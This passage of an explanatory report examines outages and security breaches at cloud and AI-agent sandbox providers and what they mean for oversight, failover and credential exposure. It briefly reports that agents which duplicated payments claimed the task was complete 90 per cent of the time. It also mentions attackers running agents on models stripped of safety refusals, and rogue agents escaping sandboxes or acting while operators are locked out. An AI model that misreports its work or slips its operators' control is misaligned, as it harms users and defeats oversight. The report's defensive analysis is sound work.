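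Google's London failure on October 20, 2026, was physically confined to one zone, but its effects spread further. According to Google Cloud (2026), staff had disconnected one of the data centre's two main power feeds for repairs after a generator test on October 14. At 6:53 a.m. local time, an underground cable fault cut the other feed. The generators should have started, but their controller measured voltage on the outside of the open switch, where the disconnected feed was still live, and so registered the building as powered. The backup controller ran the same logic and failed in the same way. The batteries lasted about five minutes. Staff connected a third, standby supply, and power returned to the data halls at 8:20, but storage devices that had stopped abruptly took hours to recover. Google counts the outage as 6 hours and 8 minutes.

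The problems spread to the region's other two zones in two ways. Customers' systems moved their work there all at once and used up the available capacity. Some regional control planes also kept sending requests to components in the failed zone and waiting for replies. Apigee X should have survived because it is meant to keep copies of its data in three separate zones, but a scheduling mistake had put two of the three copies in the zone that lost power. The remaining copy could not form a quorum, and the service returned errors for over seven hours. Cloud Run, for which Google has announced sandboxes, was also affected, but Google gives no separate figures for the sandboxes. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Royal Mail, Revolut, HSBC and Lloyds Bank among the businesses affected.

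Microsoft's outage of November 12–13, 2026, disrupted email and office services rather than sandboxes, so it is relevant to agent execution only by analogy. Microsoft blamed a defect in its July update to the gateway servers that carry traffic to Microsoft 365. Under heavy load, the defect made tasks on a server wait for one another until the server ran out of processor capacity and memory. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that tests missed the defect because Microsoft had concentrated them on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem is less severe.

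The defect did no visible harm for over three months. Then, according to Microsoft (2026), three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the gateways used for email, and North American demand was at its peak. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the next healthy one, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive. Servers that restarted met a queue of waiting traffic and failed again. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was several months old, so engineers had to write an update to restore the earlier code. The disruption lasted just under 24 hours, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). A sandbox provider whose machines all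 run the same software could fail in this way if it automatically moved work from failing machines to healthy ones.

### The patterns, and the limits of the records

Most of these outages happened during or soon after a change to the system. Even the London cable fault caused an outage because repairs had already taken the second feed out of use. Two more cases from 2026 fit this pattern. Haranas describes a cleanup job at Cloudflare that treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every customer address range it managed, and withdrew about a quarter of them before engineers stopped it. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) describes how planned power work by a supplier also cut power to the AI cloud company's networking and control-plane equipment. The 2025 AWS failure is an exception, since the automation there was doing its normal work. The drone strikes are the only case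 here in which an attacker caused the outage.

Control-plane faults nearly always stopped new work, but whether existing work continued depended on the system's design. AWS's running servers kept working for fourteen hours, while E2B's running sandboxes malfunctioned within minutes because customers' requests to them relied on the failed control servers. An agent that opens a new sandbox for each step would have stopped in either case, but one that stays in a single sandbox all day might have got through the AWS failure without interruption.

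Faults that started at a sandbox provider were usually shorter than those that started in a cloud. E2B's two worst incidents and Modal's February fault each lasted roughly 30 to 75 minutes, though milder slowdowns at E2B sometimes lasted longer. The cloud failures in Virginia and London lasted many hours, and the damage in the Gulf took weeks to repair. Automatic failover and rerouting did not reliably contain the cloud failures. Rerouting failed in Oregon, and in Virginia and London the automatic response added to the load or removed healthy capacity.

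These patterns come from a biased sample. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect, such as the failure of a large share of control-plane requests, so smaller faults may go unexplained. E2B's *Previous incidents* (2026) lists four incidents with managing or pausing sandboxes between March 5 and March 16, 2026, and closes each with a sentence saying that the problem is over. Another E2B notice names neither a cause nor an affected component. Routine changes may be overrepresented among the explained incidents because engineers can quickly identify a faulty update and reverse it, but may never publish a diagnosis of an intermittent fault.

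E2B and Modal also dominate this account partly because they publish their incidents. A provider with a sparse status page would look more reliable, whether or not it was. Second-hand figures introduce further errors. IsDown's *A fraction of new containers are experiencing errors* (2026) lists Modal's February 20 incident as lasting 129.6 hours, but Modal marked it closed the same afternoon on its own page. Even with accurate durations, customers could not rank the providers without knowing what share of requests failed in each incident. Providers rarely publish that figure, though E2B did for August 20.

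## When does an outage become a safety problem, and does a second provider help?

Most sandbox outages are inconvenient but not dangerous. An agent acts mainly by running code, so it seems unable to do further harm once its sandbox stops. If the shop owner's sandbox had failed halfway through adding up the orders, the shop owner would have lost a few minutes and could have asked again. If the agent had been misbehaving, the outage would even have helped by interrupting it.

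This argument holds for agents that only read and calculate. It is weaker for agents that send payments or run unattended for days, and weaker still once other people rely on their work. An agent may also have tools, such as an email account, that keep working when the sandbox stops because its software calls them directly.

### Actions left half done

Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a supplier, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. Either the bank never received the request, or it made the payment and the reply got lost. The agent may pay twice if it tries again, but the supplier may go unpaid if it doesn't.

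*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle this problem. Li built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and made requests to them fail in various ways. A hidden ledger recorded which actions had taken effect. The study covered nine recent models and 25,930 runs.

In plain outages, when a service clearly refused a request, agents duplicated an action in only 0.4 per cent of runs. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying, and duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs. But when the original request was still in transit, the check found nothing and the models sent the request again, duplicating the action in 56 per cent of runs. Across the study, agents that had duplicated an action reported the task as completed 90 per cent of the time.

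Waiting longer before checking doesn't fully solve this. Li proves that checking alone cannot guarantee exactly one payment unless the agent knows the longest time a request can stay in transit. In a test with delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour still duplicated the action in 16 per cent of runs. A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action, which lets the service recognise and ignore repeats. When Li let agents attach keys to every action that could otherwise be duplicated, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent.

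A service can also carry out only part of a request and still report success, as Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) describe in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. An agent that checks only whether an invoice exists, for instance, could miss that the amount is blank. Their software therefore checks the full intended result before it allows a retry.

A sandbox failure may be harder to recover from than these tests suggest, because it can also destroy the agent's record of what it has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, warns that agents can repeat irreversible actions after a restart. An agent restored from a snapshot taken just before a payment could make that payment again. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back an agent's changes.

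Rollback cannot undo an external action once it has left the system. The agent can only compensate for it, for example with a refund, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a refund is a separate operation that can itself fail. *Cordon* (2026) proposes holding back an agent's external actions until the whole task has passed its checks.

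### Agents that run while nobody can manage them

A control plane failure can be worse for oversight than a complete outage. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* classifies listing, changing and deleting resources as control-plane actions. AWS's *Static stability* explains that control planes are statistically more likely to fail than data planes, so AWS designs its services to keep existing machines running when the control plane fails. This is useful for a website, but the operator of an AI agent might be unable to see which machines the agent is using, or to delete them, while its code keeps running.

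This danger is an inference from how the systems work. None of the incidents described here is known to have involved an agent doing harm while its operator was locked out, though each part of the problem has occurred.

The clearest case came from Cloudflare, before hosted sandboxes were common. In November 2023 a data centre in Oregon lost power, which took down Cloudflare's control plane and analytics. According to *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023), the network kept carrying customers' traffic, but for several hours many customers could not reliably change their settings. Most had no access to raw logs throughout the incident, which lasted more than 40 hours. Some of those logs were permanently lost, so customers could not later reconstruct everything that had happened.

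Sandbox providers have had milder failures of this kind. Modal reported delayed task logs on March 2, 2026. On August 27, commands to pause, resume or create sandboxes in E2B's American region produced errors for about 2.4 hours, according to IsDown's *Increased error rate for pause/resume operations on US cluster* (2026). Daytona's *Post-Mortem* (2025) describes an incident of about 22 hours in which 6,389 sandboxes failed to archive, though it doesn't establish that any code kept running in them. In E2B's January 2026 failure, running sandboxes also malfunctioned, which would have hindered a misbehaving agent.

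Operators usually have other ways to intervene. If the agent loop runs outside the sandbox, they can stop the loop so that the model issues no new commands, but a script that is already emailing ten thousand customers will keep running. They could revoke the script's passwords or permissions, but this may also need a control plane. AWS's *Appendix A* lists changing a password and attaching a new policy to a role among the control-plane actions of its identity service. A time limit is a useful last resort if the machine hosting the sandbox enforces it. If the control plane must send the stop command, the limit may fail when the control plane does.

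### Hurried moves to weaker protection

People under pressure to restore a service may also remove its protections. When Cloudflare failed on November 18, 2025, some of its customers routed their web traffic around it. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Aaron Turner of IANS Research, who estimated that several well-known sites went without Cloudflare's filtering for about eight hours. Turner advised their operators to check whether intruders had got in and stayed. Other customers couldn't do the same because the portal they needed to reroute their traffic was down.

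The equivalent for agents would be to run their code on an employee's laptop or an ordinary company server, where it could reach files and passwords that the sandbox had kept from it. The outage records do not show customers of hosted sandboxes doing this. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can make a similar switch automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation, it has an optional sandbox that runs on the user's own computer. If the user has turned the sandbox on but it cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Other permission rules still apply, and an administrator can change a setting so that the program exits instead.

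### When people depend on the agent

The reassuring argument fails when stopping is itself the harm. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) describes a telecommunications fault that halted flights across the United States on November 13, 2026, and led to 12,462 cancellations. Three days later, JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in or move money for much of the day. Kerravala attributes neither failure to AI agents, so these cases show only what happens when an essential service loses a system it depends on.

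Agents could create the same dependence as they take over work from staff. If a hospital no longer has anyone who knows how to fill tomorrow's operating lists, losing the agent for three hours could delay treatment. The dependence would also make deliberate shutdowns harder. A manager who suspected the agent of making mistakes might leave it running because the hospital could not cope without it.

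### Failing closed and failing open

A system fails closed if it blocks an action when a check or component it needs is unavailable. It fails open if it allows the action anyway, as Claude Code does by default when its local sandbox cannot start. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to cause the failure. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* explains that attackers can exploit a program's faulty error handling, with fraudulent transactions among the possible results. The choice between the two depends on whether a wrong action or a missing one would do more damage.

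A payment agent should fail closed. It should start no new payments until it can confirm what happened to the earlier ones, and it should refer any unresolved ones to a person. Late payments, especially of wages, can cause real trouble, but companies can usually correct them more easily than they can recover money sent twice or to the wrong account.

During an outage, a hospital scheduling agent should lose its power to change appointments, because an unchecked change could put two patients in one operating theatre. Existing appointments should stand, and staff should be able to read the latest confirmed schedule and make urgent changes by hand. This works only if the hospital keeps a copy of the schedule that doesn't depend on the sandbox provider.

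A security-monitoring agent, which looks for intruders in a company's systems, is a harder case. If the whole company had to stop whenever the agent did, an attacker could shut the company down by disabling the agent. Ordinary work should therefore continue while the agent is down, with the raw logs kept for later inspection. Rare and dangerous actions, such as granting someone administrator rights, should wait until it is back. If the agent supervises other AI agents, there is more reason to pause them too, as long as no essential service needs them.

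Staff also need to know when monitoring has stopped, because they could otherwise take a lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. The Microsoft outage of November 2026 raised this problem. Microsoft lists its security product, Defender, and its device management service, Intune, among the affected services, and *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) reports concern about the delivery of critical security alerts. A separate system, hosted elsewhere, should raise the alarm if it stops receiving regular signals from the monitor.

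### What a second provider does to the odds

If a provider is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time (p = 0.001), a customer who uses only that provider can expect about 8.8 hours of downtime in a year of 8,760 hours.

If a second provider is just as reliable and the two fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is p × p, or one in a million. That is about 32 seconds a year, a thousandth of the downtime with one provider.

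Real providers may share a cloud, a piece of software or a supplier. Reliability engineers often represent this with a number called beta (β), the fraction of each provider's downtime that comes from causes affecting both at once. The chance that both are down is then approximately:

P = βp + ((1−β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. If a tenth of failures have a common cause (β = 0.1), the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. Together they give about 53 minutes a year when both providers are down.

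| Arrangement | Expected time a year with no working provider |
|---|---|
| One provider | 8.8 hours |
| Two providers, half of failures shared | 4.4 hours |
| Two providers, a tenth shared | 53 minutes |
| Two providers, a hundredth shared | 5.8 minutes |
| Two providers, none shared | 32 seconds |

At β = 0.1, the second provider still removes about nine-tenths of the downtime. The shared causes account for nearly all of the remaining 53 minutes, and chance overlaps for about 25 seconds. A third provider exposed to the same shared causes would therefore save less than half a minute a year. Moving one of the first two providers to a different cloud could save far more.

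The tenth is only an illustration. Nobody appears to have measured β for sandbox providers, and customers would struggle to estimate it because shared dependencies are hard to see. Even separate regions of one cloud may share a dependency. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* explains that creating or deleting a storage bucket anywhere depends on the Virginia region, where AWS checks that the bucket's name is unique. A recovery plan that begins by creating a bucket in Europe could fail because of a fault in Virginia.

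The formula also assumes that failover is instant and always works. If it fails one time in ten, downtime rises from 53 minutes a year to about 100.

### What a backup costs

Failover can itself cause the double payment described earlier. Suppose the first provider's control plane stops responding, but the agent's sandbox is still running. The customer assumes the agent has stopped and restarts its task at the second provider. Two copies of the agent are now working on the same job, and the customer cannot stop the first. Idempotency keys help if both copies use the same ones. Li found no duplicates among 432 retries that reused the original key, but both retries that used a new key produced a duplicate. The customer would need to store the keys outside both sandboxes, where the second copy could find them.

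A second provider also needs its own credentials, which give attackers something else to steal. Staff must replace them regularly and record each change everywhere the credentials are stored. E2B's June 2026 outage, which followed a password change, shows that two records can stop matching even within one company.

Security settings can drift in the same way. A customer may have spent months narrowing the list of addresses its agents can reach from the main provider, while the backup still allows connections to the whole internet. The two providers may also isolate tenants differently or keep different logs. If staff ban an agent at one provider and forget to ban it at the other, failover could let it run again.

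The backup provider may also lack capacity. On June 2, 2026, demand used up the computing capacity in E2B's American cluster, and some running sandboxes may have shut down unexpectedly. In another incident, recovery took longer because E2B could not immediately get more capacity in the affected region. A surge of requests for new sandboxes has also overwhelmed one of E2B's storage caches. These problems involved E2B's own traffic. If a large competitor failed and its customers all arrived within a few minutes, the strain would probably be greater, and the backup provider's existing customers could lose service too.

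Cloudflare had a similar rush of requests in 2023, when it moved part of its control plane to a recovery site in Europe. The requests that had been failing all arrived at once and overwhelmed the site. Prince reports that engineers had to limit the traffic and that the site took more than four hours to stabilize. The shift of Teams traffic that helped trigger Microsoft's November 2026 outage was also a failover, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026).

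Testing can find some of these faults in advance, but only if the test resembles the real failure. Cloudflare had tested shutting down each of two of its three Oregon data centres, and part of the third. It had never shut down the whole of the third, so it missed that services meant to survive such a loss depended on two logging systems that ran only there. BTW Media's *The region customers can leave but not always escape* suggests asking whether spare capacity already exists, whether credentials work and whether staff can still communicate if the provider is down.

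Disaster-recovery tests carry some risk too. Workday, which supplies personnel software, had an outage on November 13, 2026, that affected more than 10,000 companies. Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026) traces it to one of these tests, which touched live data.

A rarely tested backup provider may add more risk than it removes for a payment agent that can safely wait an hour. A hospital has a stronger case for a second provider, but it should still print tomorrow's appointments so that staff can use the paper copy if both providers fail.

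## What could an attacker reach by compromising a provider?

An intruder who breaks into a sandbox provider can copy what it stores or change what it runs, and unlike in an outage, every sandbox may keep running normally. Customers also give providers keys to other systems, so the damage can spread well beyond the provider's own machines. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one failure or compromise can affect.

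Most of the evidence comes from companies that build or host customers' software, which is close to what sandbox providers do. Vercel and Northflank, which both had break-ins in 2026, also sell sandboxes. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was a different kind of event, since Modal's executives said nobody had hacked Modal itself, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026).

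### What a provider holds

Suppose the shop owner now wants the agent to compile a weekly report from the shop's database and email it to staff. The sandbox needs the database password and a key for the email service. Developers usually supply these as environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. The provider can store them encrypted but has to decrypt them for the sandbox, so an intruder who gets far enough into the control plane may be able to decrypt them too. Stolen credentials keep working after the provider removes the intruder, so someone has to replace ("rotate") each one.

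Keys to AI models are especially easy to turn into money, because a thief can use the models or sell access to them while the owner is billed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A provider may also hold source code and data. Cancelling a stolen key makes it useless, but a customer has no similar remedy for stolen files. A running sandbox may hold few files, but paused sandboxes accumulate, and their saved memory can include passwords that a program had loaded.

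If an attacker altered a base image, every sandbox later started from it would run the attacker's code. Daytona stores its own copies of images, which helps during a Docker Hub outage, but a copy of a compromised image would remain after Docker Hub had removed the original. An attacker could also feed false results to an agent's model and perhaps steer its use of other tools, such as email, though this danger is still hypothetical.

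An attacker can reach furthest through software updates, because customers install them on their own machines. E2B's development kits run on developers' laptops and company servers, outside any sandbox, so a tampered release could steal any data accessible there. It could also reach customers who host E2B's open-source system themselves and send E2B no data.

### CircleCI, 2022–23

CircleCI builds and tests customers' software on its own servers whenever they change their code. It also stores the secrets that the code needs to reach other systems, which makes it a close precedent for a sandbox provider. More than a million people used CircleCI at the time of its breach, according to SiliconANGLE's *DevOps platform CircleCI warns users about security breach* (2023).

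The CircleCI break-in began on December 16, 2022, when malware that the company's antivirus software missed infected an engineer's laptop. The engineer's job included creating access keys for live systems, so an intruder posing as the engineer could reach customers' data. CircleCI found signs that on December 19 the intruder explored its systems. On December 22 the intruder copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys from some of its databases. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the intruder also took encryption keys.

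CircleCI first learned of a problem on December 29, 2022, when a customer reported suspicious activity involving the customer's GitHub access. CircleCI confirmed the next day that someone had stolen that customer's GitHub token. On December 31, before it knew whether anyone else was affected, it began replacing all its customers' GitHub tokens. By January 4, it had worked out how the intruder got in. That day it cut off the engineer's account, removed nearly all other employees' access to live systems and replaced every server that might have been exposed. It warned customers that evening, Pacific time, 13 days after the theft.

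The Pragmatic Engineer's *CircleCI’s unnoticed holiday security breach* reproduces the email in which CircleCI asked customers to replace "any and all secrets" immediately and to search their own logs for intruders from December 21 onward. CircleCI later changed the start date to December 16 as a precaution. It had to write a script to find the secrets customers had stored, evidently because many had no complete list. It also opened its audit logs to every customer, including those on the free plan.

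CircleCI could cancel or replace some credentials centrally. It cancelled the tokens it had issued and worked with the software company Atlassian to replace all customers' tokens for Bitbucket, a code-hosting service, in under four hours. Replacing the GitHub tokens took a week. But CircleCI could not change a database password that a customer had chosen and stored on CircleCI. Each customer had to find such passwords, change them and update every program that used them.

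This took the UK's Ministry of Justice about four weeks, according to its *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023). The security company Snyk also replaced everything it had stored at CircleCI and found no sign of an intruder, according to its *CircelCI Security Alert* (2023). Snyk therefore counts as exposed and had extra work to do, but nobody is known to have used its secrets.

When CircleCI published its findings, fewer than five customers had reported break-ins to their other systems. The true number may be higher. CircleCI said it could not see whether anyone had used a stolen key at another company, and customers who never checked their logs would have had nothing to report.

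### Railway, October 2026

Railway builds and runs web applications for developers. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway that lasted about 26 hours from the first break-in to the intruder's removal. This is the most useful recent case because the attack began on shared machines that run each customer's code in isolation, the part of Railway that most resembles a sandbox service.

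| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 20, 07:28 | An intruder partly escapes a build's isolation and obtains an internal credential |
| 13:58 | An automatic alert calls the engineer on duty |
| 17:03 | Railway stops all customers' builds |
| 17:28 | Railway replaces the credential and restricts what its build servers can reach |
| October 21, 07:22 | Railway, which had restarted builds, stops them again |
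| 09:24 | Railway removes the intruder |
| 20:19 | Railway signs out every user and cancels every token |
| October 22, 22:49 | Builds work again on all plans |

Railway's own monitoring detected the intruder after six and a half hours, whereas CircleCI had needed a customer's warning. But Railway's first repair didn't end the attack. The intruder had already copied Railway's internal source code, and Railway didn't know this when it restarted builds. The code showed how the company's systems fitted together, so the intruder could find another way in much more quickly.

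Both sides also worked unusually fast, and Cooper and colleagues call the later stages "a contest of agent speed". They cite the security company Wiz, which thinks the attacker's AI agents ran on models without their usual safety refusals. They also believe the attacker wanted to get keys to AI services and sell them to people who train their own models on the output of stronger ones.

The intruder obtained and decrypted variables from at most 1.85 per cent of workspaces, the units into which Railway divides customers' projects. That is about 100,000 of roughly 5.4 million workspaces. The figure does not measure how many of the stolen secrets anyone later used.

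The other 98 per cent of workspaces also lost their builds twice, and their users had to sign in again. To a customer, a provider's response to a break-in can look just like an outage. A second provider might help with the disruption, but it could not make a stolen key safe again.

### A month of attacks

*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts Railway among at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026. Read and McCarthy added three more by November 3, including Nvidia's Brev.

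Northflank's case is the most relevant to hosted sandboxes because the company sells them. Wiz alerted Northflank at 11:43 UTC on October 30. Two hours later, Northflank (2026) told customers to replace their environment variables, and soon afterwards to assume that the intruder had decrypted all of them. Several customers confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. The parts of the platform that run customers' services, jobs and builds also had a major outage. The next day, Northflank had still not said how many customers were affected or how the intruder got in, according to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026).

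KIberblick also reports that Northflank pointed to similar internet addresses in Wiz's account of the earlier attacks. That is weak evidence of a single attacker, but it matters when estimating how much a backup provider reduces risk. Two providers on different clouds, with different software, can still fail in the same month if one group is attacking every sandbox provider. A customer who stores the same AI key with both gives that group two chances to steal it.

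At Vercel, how much an intruder could read depended on a setting that customers controlled. The break-in began at Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. Malware infected Context.ai in about February 2026, according to Trend Micro, and Vercel disclosed its own break-in that April. Customers can mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which protects its value from being read later. Vercel (2026) found that the intruder had decrypted variables without that mark. They belonged to a limited group of customers, but Vercel has not disclosed how many. Its bulletin is about stored variables and does not mention sandboxes. Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project would not help, because the stolen keys would still work on other systems.

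Two smaller platforms had break-ins in November. Apify, which runs programs that collect data from websites, detected its intruder a day or two after the activity began. By then the intruder had used one stolen credential to obtain others and open customers' accounts, according to Apify's *Security incident* (2026). On November 12, an intruder at Defang, which deploys customers' software to the cloud, copied the company's main database and the credentials it uses to run its service. Defang did not confirm this until November 23 (Defang, 2026). Some of the copied credentials could also open the code repositories and cloud accounts of customers who had connected their GitHub accounts.

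*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that researchers have also found flaws in hosted agent environments themselves.

### Tampered software

SolarWinds, an American company, sold a network-management program called Orion. In 2020 intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, inserted malicious code into its official updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed one. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in of its own. The following February the White House said the spies had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The spies could have entered many more networks, but they chose to exploit less than one per cent of the customers who installed the update.

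In March 2025 attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a small free component that more than 23,000 code repositories used in their automated builds. The altered version exposed secrets from builds that ran while it was available. The security company Endor Labs counted 218 repositories that had leaked secrets, and most of the leaked tokens expired quickly. The attackers appear to have first targeted a project run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which said they had done no damage there.

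LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to many AI models, suffered this kind of attack twice in 2026. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the March attack to the March 19 compromise of Trivy, a program that developers use to check for security problems. Five days later, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on the Python Package Index. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites a count of 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes before their removal.

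That count includes repeat downloads, so it is a poor guide to the number of victims. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock found an archive of stolen files connected to 2,488 business domains. Other estimates of the scale differ widely, and sources also disagree about how long the attack lasted. Google's investigators say a malicious version was available to install for more than six hours.

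In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) explains that on May 27 staff accidentally published a file containing the master key to a platform on which LiteLLM ran its own agents. They quickly noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On October 10 an intruder used the key to enter the platform, where an agent's stored credential gave full control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub. The company had also just loosened its approval rules for new releases, but the intruder had enough access to remove those rules anyway.

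A malicious version of LiteLLM went out at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. Staff noticed shortly before 13:00 and removed it from the Python Package Index by 13:23. The copies in LiteLLM's registry of disk images stayed up until 14:20, because the company first had to wake the people who could remove them. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the attack.

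### Stolen connections

Some attackers use a provider's connections to customers' other accounts rather than the files it stores. Salesloft's Drift, a chat tool for company websites, held tokens that let it read customers' records in Salesforce, a sales database. In August 2025 attackers stole those tokens and spent about ten days exporting data. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected, and dozens, including Cloudflare, confirmed they had lost data. The identity company Okta said its Salesforce account had rejected the stolen token because it accepted connections only from approved addresses. On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token, which cut off the attackers' access through Drift for all the victims at once.

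The cloud version of this attack is more worrying for sandbox customers. Companies that used Qubole, a data-processing service, had set up their AWS accounts to trust Qubole's. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how an intruder used credentials from Qubole's account to enter several customers' accounts and collect data and secrets between October 14 and 26, 2026. E2B's enterprise customers who run sandboxes in their own cloud accounts need to ask what someone with E2B's credentials could do there.

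### Exposure and harm

The next table compares the number of customers an attacker could have harmed with the best available count of those it did harm. The last column mixes counts of thefts with counts of what thieves did afterwards.

| Case | Exposed | Known to be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies |
| CircleCI, 2022–23 | Customers with stored secrets, on a platform of over a million users | Fewer than five had reported break-ins |
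| tj-actions, March 2025 | More than 23,000 repositories | 218 repositories leaked secrets |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | More than 700 organisations | Dozens confirmed that they lost data |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 47,000 downloads | Stolen files connected to 2,488 business domains |
| Railway, October 2026 | At most about 100,000 workspaces | Misuse of the decrypted secrets unclear |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 downloads | No public confirmations after five days |

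Headlines usually report the middle column, which can make an attack sound a hundred times worse than its known results. The right-hand column can understate the harm, because companies may never discover a theft and have reasons to keep quiet when they do. Exposure requires repairs even if nothing is stolen. The Ministry of Justice spent four weeks on them, and would have had to even if no one had tried its keys.

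The gap between the columns may also be narrowing. The SolarWinds spies seem to have chosen their targets, so most exposed customers escaped. A thief who wants AI keys has no reason to be selective, because nearly any working key is worth something and software can test thousands of them in an afternoon. The speed of the October LiteLLM attacker is consistent with this, but it is only one case and doesn't establish a trend.

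### One large provider or many small systems

A large provider can afford monitoring and staff that few of its customers can. Railway's monitoring woke an engineer, and the company had enough staff to work through the night in shifts. When its engineers fixed the flaw in its build system, they fixed it for every customer. A company that watches many customers can also see patterns that each customer would miss alone. The security firm Sentra discovered the Qubole attack by noticing similar activity at several of its clients and recognising it as one campaign.

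Organisations that run their own systems have to install each fix themselves, and they do it unevenly. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, released fixes for several critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of the flaws affected every version from the previous decade. Each website stayed exposed until its operator or hosting company installed the update.

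A partial update can leave an organisation wrongly believing it is safe. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* describes organisations that ran their own copies of LiteLLM and updated them to fix one serious flaw. Several of the versions they could have chosen still had a different set of flaws, which could let an ordinary user take over the server and steal every AI key it managed. The October attack on LiteLLM itself began on an agent platform that the company hosted, where a key the company knew was public kept working for four and a half months.

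The main argument against a large provider is that one failure there can affect all its customers at once. Suppose 1,000 organisations each run their own sandboxes, each has a 5 per cent chance of a break-in every year, and the break-ins are independent. The average is 1,000 × 0.05, or 50 break-ins a year, and in nearly every year the total falls between 35 and 65. Now suppose all 1,000 use one provider with a 1 per cent chance each year of a break-in that exposes everybody. The average falls to 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 exposed organisations a year, but all 1,000 lose their secrets together in one year out of 100, on average, and none do in the other 99.

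Someone who cares only about the average would choose the provider, but a government might not. If 50 hospitals have a break-in, other hospitals and outside specialists can help them, but nobody has the spare staff to help 1,000 at once.

Both of the calculation's assumptions are too simple. A provider with 1,000 customers' keys is a much better target than any one customer, so attackers will try harder, and its risk may rise above 1 per cent. The self-run systems also aren't independent, because they can share software packages. People and companies with no common host downloaded the bad LiteLLM releases tens of thousands of times. Willison's source found that 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had not "pinned" a version that would have kept the March release out. Pinning means accepting only a chosen version until someone changes the setting. It blocks tampered updates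 but also delays genuine fixes, so an organisation that pins everything has to check for fixes itself.

The size of the provider matters less than how much one intruder can reach inside it. In the example, if the provider divided its systems so that a break-in exposed only 2 per cent of customers, close to Railway's figure, the bad year would affect 20 organisations instead of 1,000, and the average would fall to one organisation every five years. Both figures would be better than with self-hosting. Northflank, by contrast, had to tell all its customers to assume the worst. Nobody appears to have measured any of these probabilities for sandbox providers, and before a break-in customers can rarely find out how well a provider has divided its systems.

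### Which precedents fit sandboxes

CircleCI and Railway are the closest comparisons, because both ran customers' code and held the secrets it used. Build systems often need powerful keys because they also put new software into service, whereas the shop owner's original script needed no secrets. If a customer gives an agent only the sales spreadsheet, an attacker can take only the spreadsheet. The exposure grows as customers connect agents to databases, email and code repositories.

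Railway ran several builds in one virtual machine. Providers such as E2B and Cloudflare give each sandbox its own virtual machine, which is a stronger barrier at the point where the Railway attack began. That barrier would not have helped against the CircleCI attack, which started on an employee's laptop, or the Vercel attack, which started with an employee's AI tool.

The SolarWinds attack is only partly comparable. SolarWinds' Orion software ran inside customers' networks with wide permissions, while a hosted sandbox runs outside those networks and can do little inside them unless a customer has given it access. The comparison does hold for the development kits that providers publish and for the versions of their systems that customers install themselves. The tj-actions compromise is a fair guide to the danger in shared base images, which many customers' sandboxes also fetch automatically.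 The Drift and Qubole cases matter mainly to customers who let a provider into their own cloud accounts or connect it to other services.

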